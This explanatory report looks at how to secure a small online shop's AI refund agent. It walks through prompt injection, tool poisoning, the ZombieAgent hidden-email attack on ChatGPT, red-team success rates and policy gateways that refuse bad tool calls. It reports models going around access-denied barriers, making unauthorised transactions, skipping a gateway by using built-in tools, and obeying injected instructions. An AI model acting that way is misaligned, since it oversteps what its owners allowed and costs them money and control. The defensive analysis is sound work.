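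Frontier models still don't reliably stay within their authorised scope, and OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly for that reason, according to a September 2026 Reuters report published in The Standard as *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*.

An agent sometimes overreaches after it has been refused access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model it released in September, describes tests that start just after a model has met a barrier such as an access-denied error. The model should respect the barrier, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without the outside controls that might have stopped the model. Still, the shop's agent could easily meet the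 same situation. If Shopify refuses a refund through one connector, the agent may try to issue it through the Zapier connection instead.

OpenAI also tested its models on office work in email, project management and sales software. It deliberately made the tasks hard, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused items, but each could be done safely. The table gives the share of runs with an unintended outcome, with and without a confirmation policy, a written instruction telling the model when to stop and ask the user.

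| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The transaction figure can exceed the overall figure, presumably because OpenAI counted only tasks where a transaction was possible. The 4.3% figure isn't a forecast for a shop, because the tests don't separate errors from overreach and a shop's ordinary refunds would be easier than these tasks.

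The written policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. It cut Astra's by much less, and both models still made some. An instruction such as "ask before refunding more than $50" is worth including, but the model may not always follow it.

### Text that becomes an instruction

In the other kind of failure, someone other than the owner writes the instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that language models follow instructions in any text they process, because the owner's request and a stranger's email reach the model as one run of text. The model can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. Willison, a programmer, coined the term prompt injection for this problem. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into breaking its own rules. Even if the shop's owner never tries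 to jailbreak the model, customers could still use prompt injection against it.

A customer's message is the most obvious cause of a wrong dispatch. Suppose the owner asks the agent to process return forms, and one customer, while describing a broken lamp, writes that the shop has already approved a larger refund. The model may treat the customer's claim as a fact or an order.

A service's reply is easier to overlook. When the agent looks up an order, Shopify's reply might include a note that the buyer typed at checkout. Because the buyer wrote that note, even an owner who trusts Shopify completely has no reason to trust everything it returns.

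A third route is what programmers call tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hostile instructions. The model reads the descriptions of all its tools to choose between them, so a hostile description can affect it even if the agent never calls that tool. For example, a weather tool's description could tell the model to include customers' addresses in its request.

A flaw in ChatGPT's connectors shows how the first route can work in a finished product. Radware (2026), a security company, announced it on January 8 and named it ZombieAgent. An attacker sent an email containing text that a person couldn't see, for example because it was white on a white background. If the user had connected a mailbox and asked ChatGPT to go through it, ChatGPT could read the hidden text and act on it, and the user didn't have to click anything. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability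 allows for silent account takeover* lists four forms of abuse:

- The email makes ChatGPT send data out before the user has even seen the message.
- The hidden text arrives in a file that the user uploads.
- The text makes ChatGPT store a rule in its memory, which then affects later conversations.
- ChatGPT passes the attack on to other people through the user's mailbox.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, 2025, but didn't tell Radware how.

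The stored rule would be the worst of these for a shop. An ordinary injection stops having an effect when the conversation ends, but an agent that has saved "this customer doesn't need to send items back" will keep refunding her after the owner has deleted the email. After an attack, the owner should therefore check the agent's memory as well as its mailbox.

Radware also points out that everything happened on OpenAI's servers, so a company's own security software would have recorded nothing. The checks in the shop's host would also have recorded nothing, because an app inside ChatGPT doesn't send its requests through that host.

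Radware, which sells security products, claims in its announcement that attackers are "already exploiting" the blind spot that such agents create, but the legal notice at the bottom classes that claim as a forward-looking statement. The announcement is good evidence that the attack was possible, but it names no victim and is very weak evidence that attackers used it.

### Zapier's claim about poisoned tools

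Zapier tells business customers that users can't bring third-party tools into its MCP servers and that Zapier owns and controls all the tools, "which prevents tool poisoning".

On an open catalogue, a stranger can publish a useful tool with a malicious description, or start with an accurate one and change it after people have installed the tool. If only Zapier can write the descriptions, a stranger would have to break into Zapier's systems first. A shop that takes its tools from Zapier is safer in this respect than one that collects free servers from GitHub.

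But according to the next sentence of Zapier's documentation, customers can build private integrations, for instance for software they wrote themselves, and turn them into MCP tools. Presumably the customer writes at least part of such a tool's description, so Zapier's control can't be quite as complete as it suggests. The risk is modest for a small shop, because only a colleague or somebody using a colleague's account could poison the description.

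Two other gaps are larger. First, Zapier controls the description of its Gmail action but not the emails that the action fetches. A tool that works as described can still return an email containing malicious instructions, and the model may follow them. Second, the agent's client may also be connected to other MCP servers. Their descriptions reach the same model, so a poisoned description from a free weather server could contain instructions for using Zapier's tools. Zapier can't prevent that because it doesn't supply the other server.

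Zapier gives no test results to support the claim. The claim is probably right in the narrow sense that strangers can't easily poison the descriptions of Zapier's own tools, but the shop shouldn't read it as protection against prompt injection in general. The shop should give the refund agent only the MCP servers the job requires.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three abilities that lets an attacker steal data through an agent: reading private data, reading text that an attacker may have written, and sending information out. The attacker uses that text to instruct the agent to send out the private data. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any of the three abilities.

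An owner can put the combination together without noticing, because each part looks reasonable alone. The shop's agent reads orders with customers' names and addresses, and return forms that anyone can fill in. The owner would complete the combination by adding an email action so that the agent can tell customers their refunds are on the way.

Removing the email action may not be enough, because data can leave in many other ways. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can send data to an attacker, and so can loading an image or showing the user a link to click. A single connector can also supply all three abilities. His example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public reports written by strangers, read private code and publish changes that others could see.

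Willison notes that companies usually fix such flaws in their own products by closing the outgoing channel. They can't do that for users who combine tools from different sources, and he advises those users to avoid the combination altogether.

That advice is hard to follow for a refund agent, which needs both the orders and the forms. The third ability is the easiest to remove. The shop's n8n workflow can send a fixed message to the email address already on the order, so the agent doesn't choose the words or the recipient. The owner would also have to leave Zapier's Gmail action off and prevent the agent from opening web addresses of its choice.

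The rule is about stolen data, but an agent can send a wrong refund without any data leaving the shop. The mistake requires only untrusted text and a tool that can send money. An agent without the full combination could still send $95 to somebody who returned nothing, so the shop also needs a check on the refund itself, perhaps one that tracks where the amount came from.

### How often attacks succeed

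Model makers now publish how often prompt injection attacks succeed in tests. AgentDojo, a test from 2024, was an early standard. It simulated services such as email and online banking, and hid instructions in the data they returned to an agent. Tests of this kind become outdated quickly. OpenAI has retired one called "Connectors" because recent models do so well on it that it is no longer useful for comparing them.

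Attacks can succeed more often when they are hidden in content that an agent processes, such as a return form, than when they come directly through chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of hidden attacks and about 0.05% of direct ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden attacks, so 0.21% succeeded.

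That 0.21% comes from OpenAI's own automated attacker. OpenAI uses the same approach to train its models to resist attacks, so a test by an outside company is more informative. Gray Swan, which specialises in attacking AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra. Within 15 attempts at a scenario, Gray Swan had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

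The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better still on a Gray Swan test, with an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. The two companies may have used different sets of attacks, so the figures don't rank the models reliably. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser. This is a real improvement, but even if those scenarios were a random sample, attacks could still work in up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios, at 95% confidence. The real rate could be higher because attackers don't pick scenarios at random.

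The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on where it works. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared two results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. VentureBeat also reports that an attacker able to adjust its methods succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts at programming tasks, or 2.09% with safeguards. The newer model's worse programming result may simply reflect a stronger attacker.

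None of these tests used a shop's return forms. The shop's agent is probably easier to defend than one that clicks around the Shopify admin in a browser, because it only calls a few tools with fixed fields. The owner could learn more by writing a dozen hostile return forms and running the agent on them in a test store.

### What a 1% success rate means

If each hostile message has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 500 independent messages works is about 99.3%. Each message has a 99% chance of failing, so the chance that all 500 fail is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%.

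A rate of 1% is realistic for a recent product. Anthropic measured 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 working in a browser with its improved safeguards, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk. Even at Astra's 0.21%, 500 independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. This is also why Willison is suspicious of products that promise to block 95% of attacks. He writes that 95% is a failing grade in web application security because the attacker can keep trying.

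This calculation assumes 500 hostile messages, but most return forms are genuine. If a shop gets 500 forms in a year and five are hostile, the chance that at least one of those five succeeds is 4.9%.

The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for different numbers of attempts with very strong attacks, which can be compared with what independence would predict:

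| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The gap at 100 attempts is large, probably because the 4.7% is an average over situations of very different difficulty. In some situations an attack succeeds within a few attempts, while in others it fails however often the attacker tries, so one failure is a sign that the next attempt will probably fail too. When the success rate varies between situations but stays constant within each one, assuming that every attempt independently succeeds at the average rate overstates the chance of at least one success.

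In an extreme example, fifty shops each receive 500 hostile messages, and an average of 1% succeed. If the attempts were independent, nearly every shop would pay about five wrong refunds. But the same 1% could come from one shop where half the messages work and 49 where none do. Both cases produce 250 wrong refunds, but in the second, one shop pays all of them, which comes to $23,750 at $95 each.

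Dependence can also increase losses over time, because an attacker who sees a refund go through will reuse the text that worked and may try it on other shops with the same model and similar tools. An owner can't tell from the published rates which of the fifty shops is theirs. With a working limit of $500 a day, the unlucky shop could pay at most five of those $95 refunds before the next morning, giving the owner some chance to notice.

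## Deciding by fixed rules outside the model

The shop's limits can cap its losses only if something other than the model enforces them. If the model mistakes a customer's sentence for an instruction, it may ignore the $100 limit and the owner's other instructions. Ordinary code that checks each refund against the limit will block a $420 refund regardless of what the model has read.

Models also differ in how well they resist attacks. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, five times each, and counted a scenario as failed if the model made the dangerous tool call even once. Among the models that completed every scenario, the share resisted ranged from 38% to 100%. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive, resisted half. With only eight scenarios and such a strict standard, I wouldn't read much into any single percentage. But a shop that changes models to save money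 may also change its risk without noticing, whereas a fixed check on the amount works the same way with any model.

Code is also easier to test. The owner can run last year's refunds through a rule and see which ones it would refuse. But a rule checks only the conditions somebody thought to include.

### One place that every dispatch must pass

An enforcement point is the place in the software that every dispatch must pass through and where a refusal takes effect. A program that only logs a $420 refund or warns the owner about it is not an enforcement point, because the refund still goes out. Neither is a check on the n8n connector if the agent can also reach Shopify through Zapier. After a refusal, the agent may well look for a route that has no check.

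The shop could put the check in the host or in the n8n workflow. The host can distinguish Ben's requests from the owner's, but it can't check refunds that start inside n8n. The $100 limit is better placed directly before the workflow's refund step, where it covers every refund made with n8n's Shopify credential, as long as no other workflow uses that credential. The host should still check who is making the request before it sends anything to n8n.

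An enforcement point should also fail closed, which means refusing requests when the rule, the credential or the deciding service is missing or unclear. Otherwise, anyone who can break the check can bypass it. The "Only Run If" option in n8n fails open, letting a request through when n8n can't evaluate the condition.

Failing closed delays legitimate actions. If the deciding service is down for an hour, refunds wait for an hour, which hardly matters when card refunds take days anyway. The delay matters more if the agent is trying to take a recalled product off sale, because customers can keep buying it in the meantime. The owner needs a way to do such jobs by hand.

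### The Open Agent Passport, line by line

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, an open specification for checks of this kind, published in March with working software. The passport is a signed record of an agent's identity, the kinds of action it may take, and its limits. A policy pack contains the rules for one kind of action. Before each tool call, the agent's framework calls a function known as a hook, and the tool can't run until the hook returns a decision.

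Suppose the shop's passport allows refunds of up to $100 each. The agent proposes a $42 refund and then a $420 one, and the algorithm handles them like this:

| Lines | Check | $42 refund | $420 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Is the passport active? | Yes | Yes |
| 3–4 | Does the passport include refunds? | Yes | Yes |
| 5–7 | Is there a policy pack for refunds? | Yes | Yes |
| 8–9 | Is the passport's assurance level high enough? | Yes | Yes |
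| 10–12 | Is any condition for refusal true? | No | Yes, so refuse |
| 13–14 | Does the passport require approval? | No | Not reached |
| 15 | Allow | Allow | Not reached |

Lines 1 and 2 let the owner stop the agent by suspending its passport, which takes effect within 30 seconds. Lines 3 and 4 refuse any action that the passport doesn't list, and lines 5 to 7 refuse any listed action that has no policy pack. The assurance level in lines 8 and 9 records how thoroughly the issuing registry verified the party behind the passport. The sample refund pack requires the level that comes with a verified GitHub account, which doesn't show that the agent handles refunds well.

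The amounts first matter at lines 10 to 12. The sample pack refuses a refund if the amount exceeds the limit, the currency isn't supported or the reason code isn't on a list. Because 420 exceeds the limit of 100, the software returns a refusal with the code oap.limit_exceeded. It signs a record of every decision, including approvals.

The pack requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and the software rejects any call that lacks one of them. Davis's sample payload has no field for an amount, so the software would reject a refund in that format, even one for $5.

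These rules list only reasons to refuse, so the algorithm allows any refund that doesn't match one. If nobody has written a rule about items the shop has already refunded, a second $42 refund for the same scarf gets through. The algorithm refuses every refund if the whole rule pack is missing, but it can't detect that a single rule is missing.

The order of the lines also prevents a rule that many owners would want: "ask me about anything above $100". The algorithm refuses the $420 refund at line 12, before the approval check. The owner could raise the limit to $500 and turn on approval, but the passport's limits have only one approval setting, so the $42 refund would then need approval too. The published software also didn't yet implement line 14, which sends a call to a person, so users had to build that part themselves.

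### No successful attack in 879 attempts

Uchibeke tested the system with a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers, with a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest of five levels. By March 2026 the contest had produced 1,151 sessions and 4,437 authorisation decisions, 2,419 of them refusals.

At the easiest level, the policy allowed any merchant and high amounts, and attackers succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). The model declined to propose a transfer in 202 attempts, and the policy check refused only five of the 586 proposals that reached it. At the hardest level, with the same model and a restrictive policy, none of the attackers' 879 attempts succeeded.

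Uchibeke discloses having founded APort, the company that develops and operates the software. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because participants chose which levels to try and the hardest level attracted more persistent people. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 879 would be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

I think the bigger problem is the restrictive policy itself. Uchibeke describes it in one place as "zero capabilities, $0 limit". Under that policy, line 4 refuses every transfer, honest or not, which guarantees the result of zero. Elsewhere the paper describes the same policy as allowing transfers to approved recipients within set limits, which doesn't fit the first description. Either way, all 1,911 of the software's decisions at that level were refusals, so the contest provides no example of an honest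 transfer getting through.

The contest is still useful evidence that people couldn't get past the hook by persuasion, since many of them did persuade the model. But it doesn't show how well a $100 rule separates good refunds from bad ones. A better test would randomly assign participants to policies, use a policy that allows ordinary refunds, and count both the bad refunds it allows and the good ones it blocks.

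Checks like this add little delay. The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, excluding network time. Running the check locally took 174 milliseconds because the software had to start a separate Python process. Both times are far shorter than the eight seconds that Davis's connectors wait for a reply.

### When rules conflict

A shop with more than a few rules will sooner or later have two that disagree. Under the Open Agent Passport, any refusal wins. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a runtime, the software that runs an agent and its tools, which settles most conflicts by order instead:

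1. Refuse anything on a fixed list of unsafe actions.
2. In read-only mode, refuse anything that makes changes.
3. Refuse anything that the restrictions for this particular run prohibit.
4. Apply the first of the host's rules that matches.
5. If none matches, apply the first matching rule for the agent's current mode.
6. If there is still no match, ask the user when the tool requires confirmation, and otherwise allow the call.

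Suppose the owner writes "allow refunds through the returns workflow" and, below it, "refuse refunds above $100". A $420 refund through the workflow matches the upper rule, so the software allows it and never checks the lower one. Swapping the two rules fixes this. The mistake is easy to make and easy to miss later because both rules look right.

The last step can cause a failure that is harder to notice. If the owner's only rule is "allow refunds up to $100", a $420 refund matches nothing in step 4. Agentao will allow it unless a rule for the current mode catches it or the refund tool requires confirmation. Jin and colleagues say their procedure fails closed when authority is ambiguous. It does refuse malformed calls and unknown tools, but by default it allows calls to a known tool that no rule covers. The shop should end its own list with a rule that refuses everything else.

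A fixed rule can also fail when the model supplies its inputs. In one of their examples, the runtime lets a customer-support agent send a reply only if the agent's confidence is at least 0.9. The confidence figure is among the arguments that the model proposes, so an email that misleads the model may also raise the figure. The reason code in the Open Agent Passport has the same weakness if the model fills it in. The host should look up as many of a rule's inputs as it can, because the rule is only as reliable as they are. The Agentao paper reports no measurements, so its design is untested as far as the published evidence goes.

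*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a more cautious framework called AgentBound, which combines three separate judgements about an action. The first is based on whether the agent's delegated authority covers the action, the second on the owner's signed rules, which the framework calls a constitution, and the third on a description of what the action does at the outside service, such as whether anyone can undo it. Each judgement is permit, review or deny, and AgentBound applies the strictest of the three.

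At the shop, with a $100 limit in the delegation and an owner who wants to review refunds during the holiday sale, this might give:

| Refund | Delegation | Owner's rules | Service's description | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $42 in March | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| $42 during the sale | Permit | Review | Permit | Review |
| $420 during the sale | Deny | Review | Permit | Deny |

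The order of the rules doesn't matter here, so the ordering mistake that is easy to make in Agentao can't happen. Approval also isn't enough to allow the $420 refund, because a review satisfies the owner's rules without expanding the delegation. The owner would have to raise the delegation's limit first.

Fixed rules make exceptions awkward. In AgentBound, no judgement can widen a limit that another has set, so the owner's rules can't grant Ben his $50 exception, which has to go into the delegation itself.

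Wrong refusals also accumulate across the three judgements. If each independently blocked a hypothetical 2% of honest refunds, together they would block about 5.9%. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark that could measure the actual rate of wrong refusals, but they haven't published any results.

For a small shop, I'd use a single list with the refusals at the top:

- Refuse if the amount is missing or above $100.
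- Refuse if Shopify shows an earlier refund for the same item.
- Refuse if the person asking is neither the owner nor covered by a written exception.
- Allow refunds through the returns workflow.
- Refuse everything else.

With the list in this order, a refusal always beats a permission, and the owner can read the whole policy in a minute.

### Keeping the rules away from the agent

If the rules are in a file on the agent's computer, an agent that can edit files can raise a limit from 100 to 1,000. Kodathala's system, aiAuthZ, therefore keeps the rules on a separate machine, in a gateway that the agent has no credentials to log in to. The agent can ask the gateway for a decision but can't read or change the rules.

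A separate machine doesn't help if the agent never contacts it. Kodathala tried the gateway with two agent runtimes whose built-in tools for commands, files and the web were still on. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala gives three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

- A program checks the runtime's settings and reports any built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's.
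- The agent runs on a closed network whose only way out is the gateway.
- The gateway keeps all the credentials and adds one to a request only after it has allowed the call.

The last is strongest because an agent that bypasses the gateway has no credential to use. The shop already has a version of this, since n8n stores the Shopify credential and the agent has only the webhook secret. It works as long as the agent can't find another copy of a Shopify token.

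aiAuthZ also checks who is asking. Each user signs every message with a secret key, and each tool call must refer to the latest message that passed the check. A customer who writes "the owner has approved this" gains nothing, because the text has no valid signature. Kodathala compared the full design with one that checks only a call's arguments, as the Open Agent Passport does, using nine scenarios from an earlier study of agent failures. The full design blocked all nine and the simpler one blocked four. The other five involved an impostor using a tool that the owner legitimately needs, so no rule about the tool alone could block the impostor without blocking the owner too. Kodathala wrote the simplified version himself, so the result supports the signatures without being a fair trial of the Open Agent Passport.

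Signatures would help the shop distinguish Ben from the owner, but they wouldn't protect against a hostile return form that the agent reads while doing a job the owner requested, because the resulting tool call carries the owner's identity.

With the gateway in place, attacks fell to zero for all 15 models. Kodathala acknowledges that this was close to inevitable, because the test treated the sender as someone other than the owner and the policy let only the owner use the dangerous tools.

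A test on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo is more informative because it also measured how the gateway affected ordinary tasks. The gateway allowed payments only to known recipients, and it blocked all seven harmful calls that two models proposed. But it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. No attack had succeeded against either model without the gateway, so the rule had no measured benefit in this test. The shop would make the same mistake if it refused refunds to first-time customers, who may be most of its customers.

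### Zapier's direct API calls

A large company can also leave a route uncovered. In April 2026, Zapier announced a single policy layer for "every surface where AI runs", including applications built with its software development kit (SDK), which lets a program use a customer's Zapier connections. In the same announcement, Zapier (2026) described the SDK as "governed by your policies".

According to Zapier's SDK documentation, last updated on November 13, an account's restrictions apply when a program uses a pre-built action, such as sending a Slack message, but not when it uses the fetch function to send its own request to an app's API. Zapier adds the stored sign-in to that request, and about 3,600 apps are available this way. Zapier says it plans to bring these calls under its policies.

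Zapier's MCP documentation seems to contradict this. When an agent writes its own action through MCP, the code sends its requests through Zapier's Proxy API, and Enterprise administrators can allow or block those requests. That documentation is from December 1, so Zapier may have closed the gap by then.

But the two statements are about different products, so both can be true. The December control covers code that an agent writes through MCP. It may also cover the SDK's direct calls if they use the same proxy, but Zapier doesn't confirm this in the documentation for either product. Until it does, administrators should assume that their restrictions don't apply to direct SDK calls.

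There are other ways to send a raw request through Zapier. Zapier's *Custom Actions and API Requests* describes requests that customers write themselves and send with an app's existing sign-in. Zapier advises administrators to block these API Request actions unless a team needs them. Zapier's *Configure app access settings for your Enterprise account* warns that a separate feature, API by Zapier, isn't subject to the controls on apps or web domains at all. Altogether:

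| Route | What an administrator can restrict |
|---|---|
| Pre-built action, through MCP or the SDK | The account's restrictions on apps and actions apply |
| Code that an agent writes through MCP | Enterprise administrators can block its requests for the account or for one app |
| Direct API call through the SDK | The account's restrictions don't apply |
| API Request action in an allowed app | An administrator can prohibit it |
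| API by Zapier | Controls on apps and domains don't apply |

Suppose a company with an Enterprise account prohibits the action that creates Shopify refunds. An agent then can't use that action through MCP. If Shopify is among the 3,600 apps, a program using the SDK could still send the same refund request directly, limited only by the permissions Shopify had granted. Enterprise accounts have some protection because the SDK is off until the company asks Zapier to turn it on.

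Zapier is also testing a feature that lets users set their own rules for the SDK. When a program makes a request that no rule covers, the SDK pauses until the user approves or denies it. According to Zapier's *Build up a permission policy for your SDK clients*, the feature controls only a user's own credentials, doesn't check calls to Zapier's Tables, and doesn't apply to programs that sign in by certain other methods. It's useful for a careful developer, but an administrator can't rely on it to control other users.

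The shop can avoid all of this by disconnecting Shopify from Zapier and issuing refunds only through n8n. To check coverage, the owner should list every credential that can issue a refund and where each is stored. A list of the agent's tools isn't enough, because several of the routes in the table may give access to the same Zapier connection.

### Harmful refunds within the limits

On order 1071, the agent refunded $95 to a customer who hadn't sent anything back. If the shop's limits were the only rules, all four systems could allow that refund, because the amount is below $100, the agent is allowed to issue refunds and the owner started the job. The limit caps the loss from one bad refund at $100, but most of a small shop's refunds, including most of the bad ones, are below that.

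The workflow can catch some of these refunds by checking one more fact. It can look up whether the parcel arrived and refuse the refund if it didn't, which would have stopped the $95 refund. It can also compare the amount with the price of the returned item, which would catch the $83 refund for the $38 lamp. The Open Agent Passport's rules can't look up such facts, so the host would have to fetch them and add them to the call.

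The four systems also generally check each refund separately, so two $75 refunds for one $150 return would pass unless the code keeps a running total. aiAuthZ limits how often an agent can call a tool, but that doesn't cap the total amount refunded.

The code would allow other harmful refunds even if it had all of these facts. Suppose several jackets have come back badly worn, and the owner asks the agent to list the week's jacket returns so she can inspect them before paying anyone. One customer's return form contains an instruction to refund her $60 right away, and the agent follows it. The jacket has arrived, the price is correct and the shop hasn't refunded it before. The refund is wrong only because the owner asked for a list, and the code can't catch that unless the host records her request, perhaps in an intent certificate, and checks the refund against it.

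## Checking a dispatch against the request and the origin of its data

Every standing permission allowed the $60 jacket refund, because those permissions cover everything the agent may ever do for the shop. The owner sometimes needs the agent to issue refunds, but this time she had only asked for a list.

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose the intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the user's current request permits. A gateway checks every dispatch against this certificate. When a request doesn't specify order numbers or amounts, the governance layer must also check where each value came from.

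### What goes into a certificate

Only an authenticated user's message, together with trusted details such as who sent it, can create a certificate. Return forms, attachments, web pages, tool replies, the agent's memory and the model's own earlier answers may inform the plan, but they can't add to the certificate. The jacket customer's sentence therefore can't grant permission, even if the model follows it.

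Software then works out what the message permits, using fixed rules, a language model or both. Adapted to the jacket request, Zhu and Wang's sample certificate would look roughly like this:

| Part | Value for the jacket request |
|---|---|
| Request | A fingerprint of the owner's exact message |
| Holder | The owner, the shop's agent and this conversation |
| Permitted actions | Read, summarise |
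| Denied actions | Create, update, delete, export, administer |
| Records | This week's jacket returns |
| Largest effect | No changes |
| Confidence in this reading | 0.86 |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue |
| Versions | The shop's rules and tool list at the time |

Ben's agent can't use this certificate because it names the owner. The version numbers make it invalid if the owner later changes her rules. A certificate can also expire after a number of conversation turns, or once the permitted action has happened, so that permission for one refund doesn't cover another.

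### Hidden tools and checked calls

A certificate can reduce the agent's standing authority but never add to it. The gateway allows a call only if three conditions all hold:

allowed = (standing rules permit the call) AND (certificate is valid) AND (call fits the certificate)

Because "and" joins the conditions, even an attacker who controlled the certificate couldn't get a $420 refund past the shop's $100 limit.

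The gateway uses the certificate at two points. Before the model plans anything, the gateway removes the tools that the request doesn't need. For the jacket list, it leaves tools for reading orders but none for refunds. When the model proposes a call, the gateway compares the tool, the data in the call and the likely effect with the certificate. If the owner asked for a $42 refund on order 1057, the gateway refuses a refund of $45 or one on order 1058. It may still hold a call that fits the certificate as a draft if the call is risky or if the software couldn't clearly determine what the user meant.

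Zhu and Wang tested these two steps separately on twelve made-up tasks, seven of them attacks or ambiguous requests. Two of those seven ended in an unsafe action when the system only hid tools, and none did when it only checked each call. A shop that can build just one should build the check on calls.

The certificate depends on the software reading the message correctly. If the software reads "list the jacket returns" as "process the jacket returns", the certificate will permit refunds and the agent will refund the $60. Zhu and Wang explain that as long as every dispatch goes through the gateway, a wrong certificate can't permit anything the standing rules forbid, but keeping the agent within the request also requires an accurate certificate and a correct estimate of what each call does.

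### One certificate to find, another to delete

Suppose a user writes "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve". If a single certificate covered the whole request, the agent could delete records while it was still searching and reading text that strangers may have written.

Zhu and Wang split the request into two steps, each with its own certificate. The first certificate lets the agent read records and show the duplicates. After the user picks record 123, the gateway issues a second certificate that permits only deleting that record. Hostile text in a record might still affect which duplicates the agent shows, but the agent has no delete tool at that stage.

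"Process the week's refund requests" also combines searching with changing. The agent could use a reading certificate to list eleven refunds totalling $430, and the owner could confirm the whole list at once. She could instead agree on a scope in advance, such as "items that Shopify shows as returned this week, at the price paid". She would not have to confirm the list, but the gateway would have to look up those facts for every refund.

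Certificates help less when an event starts the agent, because a certificate based on the owner's standing instruction would hardly be narrower than the standing permissions.

### Forty unsafe drafts in 198 trials

Zhu and Wang tested the gateway on OpenPort, their own platform, with invented data. One test, run without a language model, had 176 tasks, of which 102 were legitimate requests and 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. With certificates that the researchers had written themselves, the failure rate on those 74 tasks fell from 100% to zero.

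That is less impressive than it sounds because a task counted as a failure if the agent could merely see a high-risk tool it didn't need. No unsafe action went through in either condition, because OpenPort already turned risky changes into drafts.

The more useful test had 306 trials, in which three open-weight models wrote both the certificates and the calls. Each model did 34 tasks three times. The counts below follow from the rates that Zhu and Wang report:

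| Model | Unsafe drafts accepted | Unsafe actions completed | Honest tasks completed outright | Honest tasks left as drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 of 66 (24%) | 0 | 0 of 36 | 9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 of 66 (9%) | 0 | 0 of 36 | 18 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 18 of 66 (27%) | 0 | 0 of 36 | 9 |

Zhu and Wang count an unsafe draft as authority that the gateway wrongly accepted because, although no money has moved, the draft is awaiting approval. In 24 of the 40 cases, the call required more authority than the user had, and the certificate had no limit strict enough to exclude it. In the other 16, a poisoned tool description steered the model towards an action that looked like the permitted kind.

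The system completed no unsafe tasks (third column), but it also completed no honest tasks without a person (fourth column), so the first result doesn't show that it can block unsafe tasks while letting honest ones through. The honest tasks failed mainly because the model sent badly formed calls, which happened in 67 of the 108 honest trials, rather than because of the certificates.

The certificates were imprecise, though. In a separate test of 55 requests, the models identified the right kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the right records only 18% to 58% of the time. For a refund, the kind of action is easy to identify, and the harm comes from refunding the wrong order or amount.

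Zhu and Wang then rescored the same trials under stricter rules that required each certificate to state its limits in a standard form. This cut the number of unsafe drafts from 40 to zero, but it also cut the number of honest drafts from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang wrote these rules after studying the failures, so the rules may do worse on new tasks.

The study leaves a lot unproved. Zhu and Wang wrote the tasks, the correct answers and the gateway. They didn't run the models on OpenPort without certificates, so the results don't show how much the certificates added to OpenPort's existing protection. The 198 attack and ambiguous runs reuse only 22 tasks, and no person reviewed the drafts. In a smaller experiment, with tasks modelled on other researchers' tests, 24 attack or ambiguous runs produced five unsafe drafts. These included the drafts from all three runs in which the attack inflated an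 amount, which is the attack a refund agent most needs to stop.

A shop can avoid the weakest step, having a model write the certificate, because the design also accepts certificates that a product creates from the user's clicks. The owner could press "Refund this item" next to an order, and the host would fill in the order number and price from Shopify. She could no longer phrase the request however she likes, but exact limits on payments seem worth that loss.

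### Checking the agent's stated reasons

An agent can attach a reason to a call, such as "the owner asked me to refund this jacket", but that reason may be false or leave out the text that influenced the model. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) instead has the agent fill in a form with fields for the kind of request, the expected effect, the risk and any untrusted text it has read. A server compares the answers with its own records.

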